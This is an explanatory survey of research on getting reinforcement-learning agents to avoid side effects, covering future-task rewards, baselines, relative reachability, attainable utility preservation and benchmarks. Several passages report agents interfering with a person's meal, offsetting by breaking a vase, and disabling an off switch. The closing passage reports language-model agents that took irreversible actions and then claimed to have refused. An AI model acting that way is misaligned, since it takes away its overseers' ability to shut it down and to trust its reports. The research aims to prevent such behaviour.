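A designer can encourage an agent to act conservatively by rewarding it, on top of its task reward, for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tried this in small simulated worlds as a remedy for side effects, the damage an agent does because nobody told it not to. For example, a robot told only to carry a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Nobody can list everything the robot must not break, but the extra reward discourages it from breaking the vase because doing so rules out every later task that needs the vase.

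### The future-task reward

The method assumes that the agent will get a second task when it finishes the current one, and that it will start the second task from whatever state it has left the world in. The agent computes the extra reward in each state s as follows:

1. Assume that the current task ends here with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. In a terminal state it ends for certain.
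2. Draw a goal state for the second task. Each of the n states in the world has probability 1/n.
3. Find the number of moves N_i(s) that the agent would need to reach goal state i from s. The second task is worth γ^N_i(s), or 0 if the agent cannot reach the goal.
4. Average this value over the goals and multiply it by a weight β.

The extra reward is therefore

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · (1/n) · Σ_i E[γ^N_i(s)],

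where D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ elsewhere. The expectation E is there because chance may affect the number of moves. Apart from the weights, this is nearly the POWER of s when all single-state goals are equally likely.

### An average instead of an intersection

If nothing happens by chance, then as γ approaches 1, the average in this formula, like POWER, approaches the share of goals still within reach. A state belongs to the intersection region I only if that share is 1. In the six-state arena with γ = 0.99, the average is 0.99 in the hall, 0.50 on the landing and 0.17 in room a.

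Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for entering room a, where its task ends. A robot that had to stay in I could never do this task. A robot with the future-task reward weighs the 1 it would gain against the future tasks it would give up, and enters if β is below about 1.2. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the largest one that still let the agent complete its task. In the six-state arena they would have chosen β = 1, so the robot would enter the room. If two equally long routes led there, it would take the one that left more goals within reach.

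If the only possible future task is to return to the start, the formula reduces to an older method, the reversibility reward. This reward and the average over all states are equivalent as strict requirements when the agent controls every state, but as rewards they behave differently after an irreversible step. For example, breaking eggs to make an omelette reduces the reversibility reward to zero, so the agent loses no further reward if it then sets the kitchen on fire. The average over all states would fall further, because the fire makes many more states unreachable.

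However, the average also becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. Suppose a room contains many objects that the agent can break but not repair, and each goal state specifies whether each object is broken or intact. Ignoring discounting, breaking the first object makes half of the goal states unreachable. Breaking the second rules out another quarter of them, and breaking the eleventh rules out only about one in 2,000. An agent whose task requires a lot of damage therefore has little reason to avoid doing a bit more.

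### Interference incentives

An agent with this reward may also try to stop people from using things up. If somebody is about to eat a meal, every future task that involves the meal will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away.

To define this behaviour, Krakovna and colleagues choose a baseline policy π′, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They then set the task reward to zero, so that a policy π earns only

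W_π(s_0) = E[Σ_t γ^t · r_aux(s_t)],

where s_t is the state after t moves. There is an interference incentive if some policy π earns more than the baseline, W_π(s_0) > W_π′(s_0). In other words, an agent without a task would have a reason to depart from the default.

Their example has two states. From x0 the agent can stay or move to x1, which it can never leave. The baseline moves to x1 at once, so staying at x0 is interference. Both policies earn the same at the start, and after that they earn

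- baseline: γβ · F(1)
- staying: γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities of the two goals. Staying earns more whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to interfere unless x1 is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as x0.

### How the baseline removes the incentive

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed the baseline policy from the start for the same number of moves. Let s′_t be the copy's state. After a goal is drawn, the agent and the copy both head for it, and the agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. The value of goal i becomes

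E[γ^max(N_i(s_t), N_i(s′_t))].

In a deterministic world, this is the smaller of the agent's value and the copy's value. If the copy can no longer reach a goal, the agent gets no value from that goal, whatever it does. The agent also gets nothing extra for being able to reach a goal faster than the copy. In the two-state example, the copy moves to x1 and can never reach x0 again. Staying at x0 now earns only γβ · γF(1), less than the baseline's γβ · F(1).

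In deterministic worlds, the general proof starts from the fact that the larger of the two distances is at least N_i(s′_t). No policy can therefore earn more than γ^N_i(s′_t) from goal i at step t, before the common weights are applied. An agent that follows the baseline earns exactly this amount because it is always in the same state as the copy. Summing over goals and steps gives W_π(s_0) ≤ W_π′(s_0) for every policy π. The proof works for any distribution of goals, and it uses the weight 1 − γ at every step, so it covers plays in which the current task never reaches a terminal state.

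The proof fails when chance affects the moves, because random events may turn out differently for an agent that follows the baseline and for its copy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should not prevent this, but it also should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Krakovna and colleagues would like random events to turn out the same way for the agent and the copy, but they do not know how to arrange this outside a simulation.

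Like non-obstruction, the method thus protects only goals that would have been achievable by default. In terms of winning regions, the baseline removes the other goals from the family before the agent counts the goals in it.

### Sushi, vases, boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time or stays put, and earns 1 for reaching a goal. They used four designs:

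- **Sushi:** a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent interferes if it takes the dish off the belt, which also lengthens its route.
- **Vase:** a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.
- **Box:** a box blocks the way. Pushing it down into a corner is quickest, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer. Neither push is fully reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it.
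- **Soko-coin:** the agent has to collect two or three coins among as many boxes. The fastest routes push the boxes into places from which it cannot move them. The coins disappear when collected, so the task itself is irreversible.

The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. One version of the future-task reward computed the values of future tasks exactly, and the other estimated them with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal state as inputs. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other worlds) per episode at the end of training, over 10 runs for the exact agents and 50 for the network agents.

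| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

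The reversibility reward prevented damage only in the Vase world, where the agent can reach the goal without any irreversible step. It made no difference in the Box and Soko-coin worlds, because the agent lost the whole reversibility reward however it did the task. An agent that had to keep every reachable state within reach could not have done these tasks. The future-task agent averaged over goals, so it could collect the coins and still have a reason to go around the boxes.

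The Sushi results confirm the analysis of interference. The exact agent took the dish off the belt in every episode when there was no baseline, but went straight to the goal when there was one.

All the exact agents converged to the best policy for their rewards, so their rows show what the reward functions imply in these worlds. The network rows are better evidence of whether an agent can learn the method. With networks, the baseline still removed most of the interference, but with three boxes the agent left about one stuck per episode, even though the researchers accepted 90% of the full task reward when they set β.

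The researchers in these experiments counted damage that would have made some future tasks impossible. They never gave an agent a second task, so they did not test how well it could do one.

### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

The future-task reward grew out of an earlier penalty, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be the discounted reachability of state y from state x, which is γ^N if the agent needs N moves. The penalty in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is

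(1/n) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not count. In deterministic worlds, the future-task reward with a baseline creates the same incentives.

The 2018 paper compares three baseline states. An agent that compared its state with the starting state took the sushi off the belt. An agent that compared its state with what would have happened had it done nothing from the start avoided this interference, but it failed in a world where it earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, which restored the state that doing nothing would have produced. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing on its last move only. Relative reachability with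 this baseline passed all three tests, for interference, offsetting and side effects.

By 2020, the group had returned to comparing from the start, because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door, while a comparison from the start does. To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the designer reward every state in which the vase is safe, not the act of removing it from the belt, which means again relying partly on the task reward to prevent damage.

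Doing nothing can also be a poor default to compare against. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Calculating the exact penalty also requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues could compute only in gridworlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

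Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with arbitrary reward functions. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent can earn under auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts from the task reward

λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

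where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining ability as well as for losing it.

In a gridworld with an off switch, the agent can reach its goal only if it disables the switch in its first two moves. An agent with a relative reachability penalty disabled it, and so did a version of attainable utility preservation that penalized only losses, because staying switched on does not make anything harder to achieve. The full version of attainable utility preservation did not disable the switch. The future-task reward with a do-nothing baseline should fail in the same way as relative reachability. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the baseline copy of the agent can no longer reach any goal, so the extra reward neither favours nor discourages disabling the switch. The task itself caused the interference here and the penalty did not prevent it,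 whereas in the Sushi world the reward for future tasks caused the interference.

With 30 randomly generated reward functions, the full method passed all five gridworld tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test and an offsetting test, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used their baseline and absolute value. The full method used a perfect model of the world to look several moves ahead. A version without this model disabled the switch, because the difference from doing nothing was still small one step after the choice. Penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want, according to the 2018 paper on relative reachability.

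*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extends the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Living cells on a large grid grow and die by fixed rules, and the agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, so damage to them is a side effect. The agent had one auxiliary reward function, produced by a neural network that compressed each view of the game into a single number. The table compares this agent's results with those of an agent trained only on the task.

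| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| create grey cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| create grey cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a single, almost arbitrary goal gave this much protection. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the achievable value of most goals, so that any one of them can stand for many. But they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary functions worked worse than one. If they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving. The comparisons in the table used the environments in which the agents had trained.

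### When the future tasks belong to others

All these methods ask what the agent itself will still be able to do. A robot that can climb over a fence loses little by building one, although a person who cannot climb may lose a lot. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward the agent for what others can achieve after it has finished. The agent has a probability distribution over value functions V, which may belong to different agents. When it stops in state s, it receives an extra reward that depends on one of three quantities:

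- **average:** Σ_V P(V) · V(s)
- **worst case:** the smallest V(s) among the functions with positive probability
- **no worse than before:** Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the initial state

The worst-case reward is the closest of these rewards to the intersection region I. If each V is 1 when its owner can achieve a goal and 0 otherwise, the minimum is 1 exactly when all the goals are achievable.

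A small experiment shows how the three quantities differ. Several agents enter a grid at different points, and each wants to play with the same doll. The first agent chooses where to leave it. When rewarded for the average, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. When rewarded for the worst case, it minimizes the doll's distance from the agent furthest away. When rewarded for the third quantity, it leaves the doll in place, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

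In another simulated world, two agents must each build a box in a factory that has only one key. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and an agent that never gets the key loses another 100. If the first agent gives the second agent's reward a weight below about 0.011, it leaves with the key, and the first agent scores −24 and the second −123. With a weight between 0.011 and 1, the first agent spends one more step to return the key, and the scores are −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it lets the second agent go first, which swaps the scores to −33 and −25 and leaves the total unchanged.

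The agent therefore loses very little by considering others here, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave it the information it needed to do so. They do not say how an agent would learn a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, or how to compare gains between people. The extra reward can also give the agent an incentive never to finish, because not finishing avoids the penalty for what it leaves behind.

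### What a small world with known goals leaves out

In the gridworlds, the researchers know every state and treat each one as a possible goal. People do not demand all states equally often, and an average over states may give a trivial object the same weight as a precious one. An experiment in which the vase is the only breakable object cannot test whether the agent protects the objects that matter most. The 2018 paper proposes, but does not test, learning weights for states from human feedback.

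The gridworlds also have a safe default, because the agent can always stay put. They are small enough for an agent to try every move many times and learn what each one makes unreachable. An agent can't do this in SafeLife, but SafeLife's side-effect score still covers only one kind of damage, which its designers chose in advance.

Research on robot planning has since dropped the assumption that every state is an equally likely goal. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) adds the expected cost of future tasks to the cost of the current one. In one example, an ordinary planner moves an obstructing block into space that the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts the block somewhere harmless the first time. In *Anticipate & Act* (2025), a language model predicts the next household tasks, and a planner prepares for up to six of them together. Plans became shorter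 as the number of anticipated tasks increased. These planners are designed for efficiency, so they have little incentive to keep a goal achievable if it is predicted to be unlikely.

As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested the future-task reward on agents built from language models. The closest published method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), is for supervising agents more capable than their overseers. It keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but uses scores supplied by the overseers, which can be smaller models. These scores need not measure what the agent can still achieve.

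According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished systems. Some safeguards work while the agent is running, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. That safeguard resembles the reversibility reward and would have the same difficulty with tasks that require an irreversible step.

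To measure lost options directly, an agent would have to predict the results of its actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents mostly lack a model to do this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests a simpler skill, recognizing when not to act. The best of 17 models scored 59.5% on the paper's paired tasks, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.
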